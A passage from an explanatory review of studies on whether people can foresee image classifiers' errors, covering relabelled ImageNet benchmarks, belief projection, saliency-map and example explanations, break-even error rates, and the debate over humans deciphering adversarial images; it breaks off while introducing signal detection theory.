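In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in chatbots that accept pictures. They relabelled 31,250 ordinary ImageNet pictures from 625 classes, allowing several labels for each. Nearly 38% of the pictures showed objects from more than one class. In another 4.3%, the annotators found nothing from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

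| Model | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 37.1% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| SigLIP2-g | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| EVA-02 | 90.1% | 90.0% |

EVA-02 is a conventional classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. Correcting the labels cut its lead over GPT-4o from almost 14 points to less than eight, so faulty labels accounted for over 40% of the apparent gap. Kisel and colleagues counted every answer as correct when a picture had no valid label, which helps any model that had been getting those pictures wrong. Leaving those pictures out would change little, however, as GPT-4o would score 81.6% and EVA-02 89.6%.

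EVA-02's score did not improve with better labels because the model had learned ImageNet's labelling habits along with its objects. On pictures whose single new label differs from the original, EVA-02 was right only 26.8% of the time and GPT-4o 38.3%. A classifier can therefore score very well on ImageNet partly by repeating the labellers' mistakes.

A model's reported accuracy on ImageNet depends even more on how the question is asked than on which labels are used for scoring. On a sample of 625 pictures scored with the original labels, GPT-4o was right 99.6% of the time when it chose between the correct label and three random ones, 90.7% when the three wrong labels were ones that classifiers often confuse with the correct one, and 74.7% when it chose from the full list of 1,000 labels.

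Chatbots also give answers that are not on the list. Qwen3-VL called one suspension bridge "Brooklyn bridge", which a strict scoring program marks as wrong. LLaVA-OneVision, an openly available model, gave unlisted answers for 26.8% of pictures, and GPT-4o did so for 5.3%. Kisel and colleagues used a text model to replace each of these answers with the listed label closest in meaning. On the new labels, this raised LLaVA-OneVision's score by ten points and GPT-4o's by one.

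They then returned to the pictures whose new labels contradicted the original ones. Annotators saw the answers from GPT-4o and SigLIP2 along with the original and new labels, without knowing which was which. Where GPT-4o had disagreed with the new label, they accepted its answer about half the time, either alone or alongside the existing label. A plausible suggestion may have swayed them, but even careful relabelling evidently left many mistakes.

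This study used ordinary photographs and left out most hard-to-identify wildlife, so its figures don't carry over to ImageNet-A.

### Questions about photographs

People now ask vision models to do much more than name one object from a list. *NaturalBench* (2024) extends natural adversarial images to visual question answering, pairing photographs with questions that people answer easily and models get wrong.

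NaturalBench uses pairs of captioned photographs that CLIP and similar models matched with the wrong captions. From each pair of captions, ChatGPT wrote questions with different answers for the two pictures, such as whether two people are looking in the same direction. Two annotators had to agree on every answer. Each test item has two pictures and two questions, arranged so that a model that always answers "yes" or ignores the picture can't get everything right. The strictest score counts an item only if all four answers are correct, which would happen by guessing about 6% of the time.

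| | Single answers | All four correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 92.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 39.6% |

The gap looks larger in the second column than in the first, mostly because errors add up over four questions. If o3's errors were independent, its chance of getting all four right would be 0.861⁴, or 55%, almost exactly its actual score. In the first column, people were wrong on 2.5% of single questions and o3 on 13.9%, more than five times as often. The human scores come from three people. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and later models may have narrowed the gap.

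*NaturalBench* attributes many errors to a preference for certain answers, such as "yes". It measures this by adjusting the threshold between the two possible answers separately for each item, so that the model gives each answer exactly twice. This raised the share of items on which GPT-4o got all four answers right from 40.5% to 75.6%. But the adjustment also uses the fact that the correct answers are evenly split, which raises the success rate of pure guessing from 1 in 16 to 1 in 6. Some of the 35-point gain must come from this information, which a model in ordinary use would not have.

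Further training helped here, unlike on ImageNet-A. After GPT-4o was trained on half of the questions, its score on the rest, counting only items with all four answers right, rose by about 10 percentage points. GPT-3.5, which was given the questions without the pictures, stayed at chance level after the same kind of training, so GPT-4o had probably learned something about using the pictures.

For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students on a graduate AI course in October 2025 for questions that seemed easy for people but that the leading chatbots got wrong. They removed duplicates and questions that were too easy for models or too hard for people, which left 235. Only about 43 of these (18.2%) include a picture, and the pictures need not be photographs.

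On the questions with pictures, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 66.9% of the time and GPT-5.5 58.7%. That difference is only three or four questions, too few to rank the two models. The students chose questions that earlier models had failed, so the scores don't measure everyday failure rates, but newer models evidently still get many of these questions wrong. Counting objects in a picture was especially hard, and none of the models Santelmo and colleagues tested got more than 60% of the counting questions right.

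## Why people expect the classifier to see what they see, and what explanations change

Newer models still make some gross errors on clear photographs, so it matters whether human overseers can foresee those errors. In experiments, people mostly expect the classifier to agree with them. Yang, Vong and colleagues call this assumption "belief projection" in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021).

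### Projecting one's own view

According to simulation theories of social cognition, we predict what other people will think by imagining ourselves in their place. When we know little about a stranger's tastes or beliefs, we start from our own. People also treat computers socially in some ways, and even attribute personalities to them. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) build on this work to propose that people predict an image classifier much as they would predict another person. If so, people should do badly with natural adversarial images, because they find the pictures easy and will expect the classifier to find them easy too.

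Yang, Vong and colleagues tested this with 631 online participants, who each saw 150 photographs. The instructions described a robot that had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. For each photograph, participants chose which of two labels the robot would give, such as "barn" or "flagpole", so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The robot was really a ResNet-50 with a modified last layer, and it had classified 50 of the photographs correctly and 100 wrongly. One option was always the true label. The other was the classifier's wrong answer or, if it had classified the photograph correctly, a label it often confused with the true one. Participants never learned whether their predictions were correct.

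The researchers measured fidelity, the share of participants' predictions that matched the classifier's answer. If the classifier labelled an obvious barn "flagpole", a participant had to predict "flagpole" to score. Recognising an object and predicting the classifier's answer are different skills, and *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a test of explanations for a bird classifier, also scores them separately.

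The table compares three imaginary participants with the 76 real ones who received no explanations.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Knows the classifier perfectly | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Knows every object and always projects | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Real participants | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% |

On the classifier's errors, people did much worse than chance. They expected the correct label about two-thirds of the time.

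Seven people who were not participants had rated whether they could tell the two categories in each pair apart. The more familiar the pair, the better participants predicted the classifier's correct answers and the worse they predicted its errors. Most people can tell a barn from a flagpole, so they expect the classifier to distinguish them too. Someone who cannot tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier may more readily accept that the classifier could choose either.

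These results could also be explained by a belief that image classifiers are very accurate. Someone with that belief would choose whichever label looked true, and would have to guess about the terriers. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people do tend to overestimate how well AI systems perform relative to themselves. Some participants may also have just named what they saw instead of predicting the classifier's label. Participants earned a flat $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work, roughly six seconds per photograph, with no reward for accurate predictions.

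Tasks without a correct answer give cleaner evidence, because a belief that AI is accurate doesn't tell anyone what it will choose. For *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked people to make economic choices, for example about taking risks or waiting longer for a larger payment. The participants then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they came close. He and colleagues describe each prediction as

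predicted choice = ρ · (own choice) + (1 − ρ) · (average human choice) + r · b,

where b is the difference between the AI's real choice and the average human one. Someone with accurate beliefs would have ρ = 0 and r = 1. A ρ above 0 means that people project their own preferences onto the AI. An r below 1 means that they think it is more like people in general than it really is.

The data ruled out both ρ = 0 and r = 1. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the AI's, and people with different preferences made different predictions about the same AI. Participants projected their own choices onto the AI about as strongly as onto other people. Those with more experience of generative AI projected about as much as the others, and their predictions were no more accurate.

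Judgements of difficulty show a similar pattern. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) used mathematics tasks on which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict how it would do, and their mistaken beliefs persisted after they had seen many of its results. They were less likely to overuse the AI when the experimenters made it seem less human. Neither of these studies involved photographs, but they make it likely that projection is one reason people miss a classifier's errors. General trust in AI is probably another reason.

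People don't assume that every machine works as they do. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) gives the example of calculators, which are very unlike people but behave as users expect. Users know what a calculator can and cannot do. They have no simple way to tell what an image classifier can do when it recognises most squirrels but calls one of them a sea lion.

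### How Bayesian Teaching chooses explanations

If projection is the problem, an explanation might help by showing people that the classifier uses different evidence from theirs. The Rutgers University group that ran the 2021 and 2022 studies tried two kinds of explanation, saliency maps and example pictures of the two possible labels. They chose both using a method called Bayesian Teaching, in which a program tests possible explanations on a simulated learner and favors those that lead the learner to the classifier's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

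Suppose the classifier has labelled a barn "flagpole". The program draws two flagpole pictures and two barn pictures from the training set. The simulated learner, which is itself built from a ResNet-50, then classifies the new photograph using these four examples. In the 2021 version, its probability for the classifier's answer was

f = p(photo | flagpole examples) / [p(photo | flagpole examples) + p(photo | barn examples)].

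The program counted a set of examples as helpful if f was above 0.8. If the photograph were five times as probable given the flagpole examples as given the barn examples, f would be 5/6, or about 0.83, and the set would count as helpful.

The saliency maps apply the same idea to pixels. The program makes 1,000 random masks, each of which hides parts of the photograph, and records the probability qᵢ that the network still gives its answer under mask mᵢ. The map is the weighted average of the masks:

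map = (m₁q₁ + … + m₁₀₀₀q₁₀₀₀) / (q₁ + … + q₁₀₀₀).

The explanation is a map that gives a pixel a high value if the classifier tended to give its answer when that pixel was visible. Making the map requires running the classifier on the photograph, so it can't help anyone decide beforehand which photographs to keep away from the classifier. The experimenters hid the classifier's answer only to test whether the map helped people understand how the classifier behaves.

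In the 2021 study, 66 participants received named labels, helpful examples and maps. Their fidelity was higher than that of people without explanations when the classifier was wrong (44.0% compared with 32.5%), but lower when it was right (78.9% compared with 85.3%). Yang, Vong and colleagues also compared all the groups that saw maps with all those that did not, and found that maps weakened the effect of familiarity, so people were more willing to expect an error on a photograph they found easy.

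Examples, by contrast, did not significantly change fidelity on average. Helpful sets did better than randomly chosen ones, but only when the classifier was right. When the classifier was wrong, the simulated learner's probability had no relation to how well people predicted the classifier's answer. Examples that led the learner to label a barn as a flagpole did not lead people to expect the classifier to do the same, probably because the learner is built from the same kind of network as the classifier and can share mistakes that people do not make.

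### A Bayesian model of how people read saliency maps

Yang, Folke and Shafto built a model of how a person interprets a map. According to their model, we compare the map with the one we would have drawn. If it highlights the area we would point to when explaining "toaster", we become more confident that the classifier answered "toaster".

Write x for the photograph, e for the map and c for a possible label. The model combines the person's expectation with the evidence from the map by Bayes' rule:

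P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) · P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) · P(c′ | x),

where the sum covers both labels on offer. The prior, P(c | x), is how likely people think it is that the classifier will answer c before they see a map. Belief projection enters here, because the true label usually gets most of the probability. The likelihood, p(e | c, x), depends on how closely the map resembles a person's own drawing for label c:

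p(e | c, x) = λ · exp[−λ(1 − s)],

s = Σ eᵢdᵢ / (√Σeᵢ² · √Σdᵢ²).

Here eᵢ and dᵢ are the values of pixel i in the map and the drawing. The similarity s is 1 if the map and the drawing have the same pattern and 0 if they do not overlap. The number λ controls how quickly the likelihood falls as they become less alike, and is the only number the researchers had to fit to people's answers.

In an invented example, people see a toaster and a quill in one photograph and think there is an 80% chance that the classifier will label it "toaster". The map has a similarity of 0.3 to their drawing for "toaster" and 0.9 to their drawing for "quill". With λ = 4, the map multiplies the odds of "quill" by exp(4 × 0.6), or about 11. These odds were 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so they rise to about 2.8, and people should now think there is a 73% chance of "quill".

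The researchers tested the model using three kinds of data on the same 89 photographs. First, 41 people predicted the classifier's answers without maps, and their average choices supplied the prior. Another 65 people outlined the areas they thought mattered for the true labels, and 72 did the same for the alternatives. Finally, 46 people predicted the answers with the real maps. The classifier, a standard ResNet-50, had labelled 30 of the photographs correctly and 59 wrongly, and about half of the errors came from ImageNet-A. The researchers had preregistered the experiment by publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collected the data.

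Without maps, people expected the classifier to give the correct label in 73% of trials, although it was right on only 34% of the photographs. Their fidelity, or how often they correctly predicted the classifier's answer, was 33% when the classifier was wrong and 86% when it was right. Maps raised the first figure to 47% and lowered the second to 83%. Across the photographs, the model's predictions of fidelity with maps had a correlation of 0.86 with people's actual fidelity.

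That correlation, which was not part of the preregistered plan, makes the model look better than it is, because the prior comes from real people's answers about the same photographs. With or without maps, fidelity was high when the classifier was right and low when it was wrong, so a model that ignored the maps would probably also have done well. Yang, Folke and Shafto ran a better test by comparing the full model with the prior alone. They fitted the model to 88 photographs at a time and predicted the remaining one. The full model's average squared error was lower by 0.014, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.024. This small improvement suggests that people do compare the map with what they would have drawn. The model also did worse when the researchers replaced the similarity measure with a simple pixel-by-pixel difference.

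Under this model, an accurate map can also mislead. If a classifier gives the right answer for an odd reason, the map will not look like what a person would draw for the true label, and the person may wrongly expect an error. If the classifier responds to the object itself but mislabels it, the map looks reassuring. The second case could be fairly common, since the highlighted area in Li and colleagues' saliency maps overlapped the object in about 30% of the ImageNet-A errors they examined. In the 2022 experiment, fidelity was lower with the map than without it on 33 of the 89 photographs, though with only about 40 people in each group, some of these drops must be due to chance.

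### Maps and examples on natural adversarial images

The 2022 study treated all errors alike, but an earlier experiment with the same design separated natural adversarial errors from ordinary ones. For *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) divided 160 participants into four groups of 40. One group saw no explanations, and the others saw saliency maps, examples, or both. As in the 2022 study, there were 89 photographs: 30 ordinary ImageNet pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, 29 that it had labelled wrongly, and 30 wrongly labelled pictures from ImageNet-A.

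The photographs came from the same 30 categories. For example, the classifier labeled one ordinary picture of an accordion "vacuum" and one from ImageNet-A "breastplate". To choose examples, the program tried up to 200 sets of four pictures for each photograph, retrained the last layer of the simulated learner on each set, and stopped at the first set that gave the classifier's answer a probability above 0.8. It found no such set for one of the 30 ordinary errors, so the researchers left that error out.

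The paper gives its results as coefficients of a logistic regression. These add up to a log-odds value L, which converts to a probability q by

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−L)).

For a natural adversarial error without an explanation, L is −1.06, which gives a fidelity of 25.7%. Adding a saliency map raises L by 1.01 to −0.05, and fidelity to 48.8%. The table shows the same conversion for every combination.

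| | No explanation | Saliency maps | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural adversarial errors | 25.7% | 48.8% | 35.4% | 47.0% |
| Ordinary errors | 27.5% | 43.8% | 32.1% | 38.9% |
| Correct answers | 97.3% | 94.7% | 88.4% | 87.9% |

These figures are for a typical participant and a typical category. Averages over all participants would be less extreme, because they include people who differ a lot from the typical one. This may be why the 2022 study found 33% and 86% where the first column has about 26% and 97%.

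Without explanations, people found natural adversarial errors no harder to foresee than ordinary ones (a difference of 0.09 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.10). Yang, Folke and Shafto found no clear difference in their pilot work either, so they combined the two. Belief projection predicts this result, because if people judge only by how easy a picture is for them, it makes no difference whether the classifier's mistake is common or bizarre. With about 30 photographs of each kind, though, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

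Maps helped people more than examples did. Folke and colleagues describe the improvement on adversarial errors as about four times larger, but their coefficients give 23 percentage points for maps and 10 for examples, which is less than two and a half times as much. People did slightly worse with both than with maps alone. Maps also helped more with adversarial errors than with ordinary ones. The researchers suggest this is because the classifier is more likely to respond to strange parts of an adversarial picture. But even with maps, people did no better than chance on adversarial errors.

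People who become suspicious of every answer will also predict more errors, so higher fidelity on errors doesn't by itself mean that they have learned to tell errors from correct answers. This general suspicion is hard to see in percentages, because fidelity on correct answers started at 97% and a moderate increase in suspicion could lower it by only a few points. In log-odds, which allow for the high starting point, maps moved people away from the true label by 1.01 on adversarial errors, 0.72 on ordinary errors and 0.70 when the classifier was right.

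Maps made people doubt the classifier's correct answers about as much as its ordinary errors, and only somewhat less than its adversarial ones. In the larger experiment by Yang, Vong and colleagues, the shift away from the true label was 0.43 on errors and 0.56 on correct answers. The averages from the 2022 experiment are more encouraging, with shifts of roughly 0.6 on errors and 0.2 on correct answers. Much of the maps' effect seems to come from reminding people that the classifier can be wrong. A plain warning about how often it errs might do much the same, but none of the three experiments tested one.

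### The break-even point

In these experiments the classifier was wrong on about two-thirds of the photographs. That flatters the explanations, because they help on errors and do harm on correct answers. A classifier in use is usually right. Let p be the share of pictures that it gets wrong, g the gain in fidelity on errors and l the loss on correct answers. The overall change in fidelity is

p · g − (1 − p) · l,

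which is zero when

p = l / (g + l).

For saliency maps and natural adversarial errors, g is 23 points and l is 2.6, so the break-even point is 2.6/25.6, or about 10%. If the classifier makes such errors on fewer than about 10% of pictures, the maps lower overall fidelity.

Suppose the classifier gets 50 of 1,000 pictures wrong. With maps, people would foresee about 12 more of the errors, but they would also wrongly expect an error on about 25 more of the 950 correct answers. If it got 200 wrong, they would foresee 46 more errors, but wrongly expect an error on about 21 more of the 800 correct answers.

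The same calculation gives higher break-even points for the other explanations.

| Experiment | Explanation and type of error | Gain on errors (points) | Loss on correct answers (points) | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folke and colleagues | Maps, adversarial | 23 | 2.6 | 10% |
| Folke and colleagues | Maps, ordinary | 16 | 2.6 | 14% |
| Folke and colleagues | Maps and examples, adversarial | 21 | 9.4 | 31% |
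| Folke and colleagues | Examples, adversarial | 10 | 8.9 | 48% |
| Yang, Folke and Shafto | Maps, both types | 14 | 3 | 18% |
| Yang, Vong and colleagues | Maps and examples, ordinary | 11 | 6.4 | 36% |

These estimates are rough because the losses on correct answers are small and hard to measure. In the 2022 experiment, the loss of 3 points has a standard error of about 4, so the true loss could be zero or more than 10. The calculation also assumes that people would read the maps the same way if errors were rare, which none of these experiments tested.

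Overall fidelity also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. In a hospital, failing to foresee an error may be much worse than doubting a correct answer. If it is w times as bad, the break-even point falls to

p = l / (w · g + l).

With w = 10, maps are worth having if the classifier gets more than about 1.1% of the pictures wrong. This is a reasonable case for using maps where errors do serious harm and checking takes little effort. But if maps help mostly by making people more suspicious in general, a simpler way of doing that might work as well.

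Belief projection looks more sensible when errors are rare. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of images, someone who always expects the correct label has a fidelity of 95%. The typical participant would score 93.7% without explanations and 92.4% with maps. Expecting the classifier to be right is the best simple guess in that case, but someone who always does so will never anticipate an error.

### Other tests of explanations

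A saliency map of the new photograph may reveal something about the classifier's answer for it without teaching people how the classifier generally behaves. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested whether maps teach people this general behavior. Sixty-four people with technical backgrounds predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Beside each photograph they saw 12 similar ones, along with the network's answers for them. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for the 12 similar photographs, but nobody saw a map for the new one.

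People with maps predicted 60.7% of the network's answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them. Showing the network's scores for the possible labels made no significant difference. Maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought mattered to the network, the share that a map could have highlighted, such as ears or legs, rose from 54.6% without maps to 83.9% with them. But knowing that legs matter doesn't tell people how the network will label an image in which the legs are half hidden.

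Participants in this study earned 50 pence for each correct prediction, so they had a reason to predict the network's answer and not just name the animal. They still expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, when it was right in only 42.9%. With maps, they still did slightly worse than chance, both on animals that the network missed and on animals that it falsely detected. Each of these two results comes from only four photographs, which the researchers had chosen to be neither very easy nor almost impossible to predict.

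People do much better when they already know that the classifier is wrong. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed online workers photographs that a classifier had mislabelled and told them the true label. The workers then had to pick the classifier's wrong answer from five options. Without maps, they were right 81% of the time in one experiment and 73% in another, where guessing would give 20%. The other four options were random ImageNet labels and often easy to rule out. Still, the results suggest that people can often see why a picture might get a particular wrong label, even though they rarely expect the error.

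Saliency maps lowered these workers' scores to 73% and 63%. A difference between the tasks may explain why this seems to contradict Folke and colleagues. A map can help someone who expects the classifier to be right by raising doubts. Shen and Huang's workers already knew that there was an error, so only the content of the maps could help them, and it did not. Seeing five maps for every photograph may also have confused them. The harm was clearest when the wrong label named something that looked like the real object or when the label came from the background. For background errors in the better-controlled experiment, the share of correct guesses fell from 59% to 41%. That result comes from just 18 photographs, but misleading backgrounds also cause many natural adversarial errors.

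Similar pictures may be more useful than maps if people also get feedback. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University (*Won't You See My Neighbor?*, 2022) asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label each of 60 photographs as related to baseball. The photographs came in three blocks of 20, and participants learned the classifier's answer after every prediction. In the last two blocks, one group also saw the four pictures most similar to the photograph according to the classifier's internal features.

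| Correct predictions out of 20 | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| With similar pictures (second and third blocks) | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

The classifier was right on 14 photographs in each block, so someone who recognised every picture and always expected the classifier to be right would score 14. The group that saw only the photographs never scored that high. They recognised about 98% of the pictures, so they must have lost points by expecting errors on photographs the classifier got right. Seeing similar pictures as well raised the other group's score to just above 14 in the last block.

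People who saw the similar pictures made this small gain, but they unexpectedly became worse at saying for themselves whether the photograph was about baseball. Their accuracy fell from 98.9% in the first block to 92.4% and 93.4% in their two blocks with similar pictures. The researchers had deliberately chosen photographs whose neighbours often belonged to the other category. This could be a serious problem for an overseer, because an explanation that brings people's judgements closer to the classifier's output may also make them worse at recognising its mistakes.

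The wider literature on saliency maps is just as mixed. Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*. Of the 47 that tested saliency maps against no explanation, 55% found a benefit on at least one measure, 30% found harm on at least one, and 70% found no effect on at least one. Many studies found more than one of these. When people had to judge or predict the AI's answers, maps mostly helped when the AI was wrong and had no effect or did harm when it was right, as in the Rutgers experiments. No study in which people predicted the AI's answer found a consistent benefit.

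Müller found the best evidence that maps help in tasks where people looked for a systematic fault, such as a classifier that relies on the background. Maps did not help people predict which of two similar fox species a classifier would choose, probably because the maps looked almost the same whether the classifier was right or wrong. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a control group that saw maps of what naturally stands out to the eye, made without reference to the classifier. These people predicted the classifier's answers less well than people who saw no map.

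A recent test without human participants suggests that some saliency maps contain little information for people to use. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two classifiers on chest X-rays from one hospital and evaluated more than 300,000 decisions by each, there and at two other sites. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the relevant part of the chest, then added this measure to an error detector that used the classifier's confidence. The addition never raised the detector's area under the curve, a score with a maximum of 1, by more than 0.011. For one of the classifiers, the relation between the maps and correct answers reversed from one hospital to another, so the detector became worse at a new site.

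## When people can tell which images a classifier will get wrong

Without explanations, a typical participant in the experiment by Folke and colleagues foresaw only about 26% of natural adversarial errors, as expected from belief projection. But using what looks like much the same task, Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023) report in *When will AI misclassify?* that people with no special training can often say which photographs will fool a machine, and even what the machine will mistake them for. Both findings can be true, because the experimenters asked participants different questions and gave them different information.

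### Telling hard pictures from easy ones

Nartker and colleagues ran five experiments with natural adversarial images. In the first, participants accurately predicted which photographs machines would misclassify. In the next three, they predicted how machines would misclassify the images. The source of the error is sometimes obvious, as when a machine labels a bird casting a shadow "sundial" or a straw beach umbrella "broom". In these first four experiments, participants had to choose between two options, so they would be right half the time by guessing. In the fifth, the photographs appeared one at a time in a continuous stream, and participants could still anticipate the errors.

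*When will AI misclassify?* uses the experiments on wrong labels to argue that people do more than notice when a picture is an unusual example of its kind, though that alone might be enough to do well in the first experiment. To predict the label "sundial" for a picture of a bird standing over a long shadow, people have to notice what the shadow looks like, because being an odd picture of a bird doesn't by itself suggest a sundial.

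Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, measured a similar ability on ordinary ImageNet pictures. They first compared 13 networks, mostly versions of ResNet-18 that differed in details such as the learning rate or the order of the training pictures. All 13 got the same 48.2% of ImageNet's validation pictures right and the same 14.3% wrong. The researchers call the first group "trivial" and the second "impossible". Nine people then saw 149 pairs, each with one trivial and one impossible picture, and chose the picture they thought would be harder for a network. They were right 81.4% of the time, with individual scores between 72% and 89%.

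The paper concludes that even people without machine-learning experience can do this, but only two of the nine participants knew nothing about research on such networks. The participants also tended to make mistakes on the same pairs. Their average error consistency was 0.59, where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is complete overlap. They were probably using many of the same cues, so asking several people about each picture would correct fewer mistakes than if their judgements were independent.

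Meding and colleagues asked eight people to describe 300 pictures to find out what those cues might be. The set had 100 trivial, 100 impossible and 100 intermediate pictures. Networks were right 64% of the time on pictures with a clear main category and 37% on pictures without one. They were right 61% of the time when the object's position, size and viewpoint looked normal, and 34% when its presentation was very odd. The networks also did worse on pictures with more kinds of object.

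The type of object is another clue. About 60% of bird pictures were trivial and fewer than 5% were impossible. For tools, containers and similar objects, the figures were 20% and 10%. The published procedure does not match the two pictures in a pair by class, so an observer could improve their score just by guessing that a spatula is harder than a hamster. This clue could not help observers in the 2022 experiment by Yang and colleagues, because the correctly and wrongly classified pictures came from the same classes.

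It is unclear whether people would do better or worse than 81.4% on natural adversarial images. Many of the impossible pictures are easy to spot because they contain several objects, whereas the students who built ImageNet-A kept only clear pictures showing one of the listed objects. But Li and colleagues found that ImageNet-A's backgrounds are more cluttered and unusual than ordinary ImageNet's. If a test mixed the two collections, people could use the backgrounds to tell which pictures came from ImageNet-A.

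### The dispute over crafted images

Researchers had already debated whether people can predict a machine's wrong answers to images made to fool it. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone describe eight experiments, most with about 200 online participants. Participants learned that a machine for naming pictures sometimes "gives surprising answers" and that the pictures they would see had caused such answers. In all but one experiment, they had to guess the machine's answers.

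Many of the pictures were "fooling images", abstract patterns that an algorithm had evolved until the network AlexNet confidently gave them a label such as "bagel" or "pinwheel". In the first experiment, participants chose between AlexNet's label for a pattern and a random label from the other patterns, and they picked AlexNet's 74% of the time. Other experiments used coloured static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a small altered patch in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with a misleading surface.

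Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants (81% to 98%) who agreed with the machine more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers calculated the average agreement from the same data.

| Pictures | Options | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
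| Fooling patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns | 48 labels, predicting the machine's answer | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling patterns | 48 labels, naming the picture oneself | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | Eight pictures for one label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | Nine other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered patch | Machine's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
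| Objects with a misleading surface | Machine's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most when there are many options. With 48 patterns and 48 labels, someone who guesses will match the machine once on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with it. They also counted half of the people with exactly one match. By this measure, 88% of participants agreed with the machine when they tried to predict its answer. But the probability of k matches by pure guessing is

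P(k) = [48! / (k! (48 − k)!)] · (1/48)ᵏ · (47/48)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ,

which gives 37% for one match and 26% for two or more. By the same count, about 45% of blindfolded participants would therefore have "agreed" with the machine. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched it on even half of the patterns.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments. They suspected that people were ruling out labels that obviously did not fit, so they took ten of the patterns and changed the alternatives. When the three other labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. When the three others shared some visible feature with the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%. For example, the network had labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", and the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network had given its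 answers with over 99% confidence, although it could also have chosen any of these alternatives.

Agreement also depended on which pattern represented a label. A separate group looked at five patterns for each of the ten labels and chose the ones most and least like the thing named. People agreed with the network more often than chance on the most similar patterns and less often than chance on the least similar, although the network was equally confident about both. In another experiment, the researchers made their own images of visual static, and people matched them to labels no better than chance, both overall and for each image.

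Zhou and Firestone proposed the "knowable noise" conjecture about attacks on systems that recognise ordinary pictures about as well as people do. They suggested that when an attack visibly changes images and the results also fool other systems, people will tend to think the images resemble the label the machine gives them.

In one of their five experiments, Dujmović and colleagues chose 20 patterns to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. People again did better than chance when the alternative labels were random, but slightly worse than chance when the alternatives looked similar. Two of the networks would agree on a label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person would agree only about 10% of the time. So the patterns look more like the machine's label than like a random one, but people often think another label fits better. This is not quite a refutation,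 because AlexNet, one of the ten networks, recognises ordinary pictures much less well than people do.

The original experiments show that people who know a machine has made a mistake can use visible features to narrow down what the mistake was, but not that people and machines see alike. *Adversarial Analysis of Zhou Firestone render*, a commentary from April 2019, made this objection soon after the experiments were published. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that their participants recognised the objects. They compare the patterns to a cloud that looks like a dog but doesn't appear to be one. A classifier cannot make this distinction, because it has to choose whichever label fits best.

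Dujmović and colleagues show that much of this success depended on easy alternatives. But they chose the similar-looking labels by eye to be tempting, so the 28.5% figure comes from a deliberately hard test. Even in the original data, average agreement was above chance in all eight experiments. Someone supervising a classifier also seldom needs to know the exact wrong label, since noticing that a straw umbrella could pass for a broom or a mop is reason enough to be suspicious. Neither side tested whether people can tell pictures that fool a classifier from pictures that don't, because every picture they used had fooled one.

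The criticism about alternatives may also apply to natural photographs when people choose between wrong labels. People can more easily pick "broom" for a straw umbrella when the alternative is "violin" than when it is "mop". The criticism does not apply when people choose between pictures, as Meding's observers did.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory treats how well a person can distinguish two kinds of case separately from how willing they are to report one of them. Here, sensitivity is how well someone can tell pictures the classifier will get wrong from those it will get right, and the threshold is how suspicious a picture must look before they say "it will fail".

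Suppose each photograph gives a person an impression, x, of how likely the classifier is to fail. For pictures the classifier gets right, x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For pictures it gets wrong, the curve has the same width but its mean is d′, the person's sensitivity. If d′ is 0, the person cannot tell the two kinds of picture apart.

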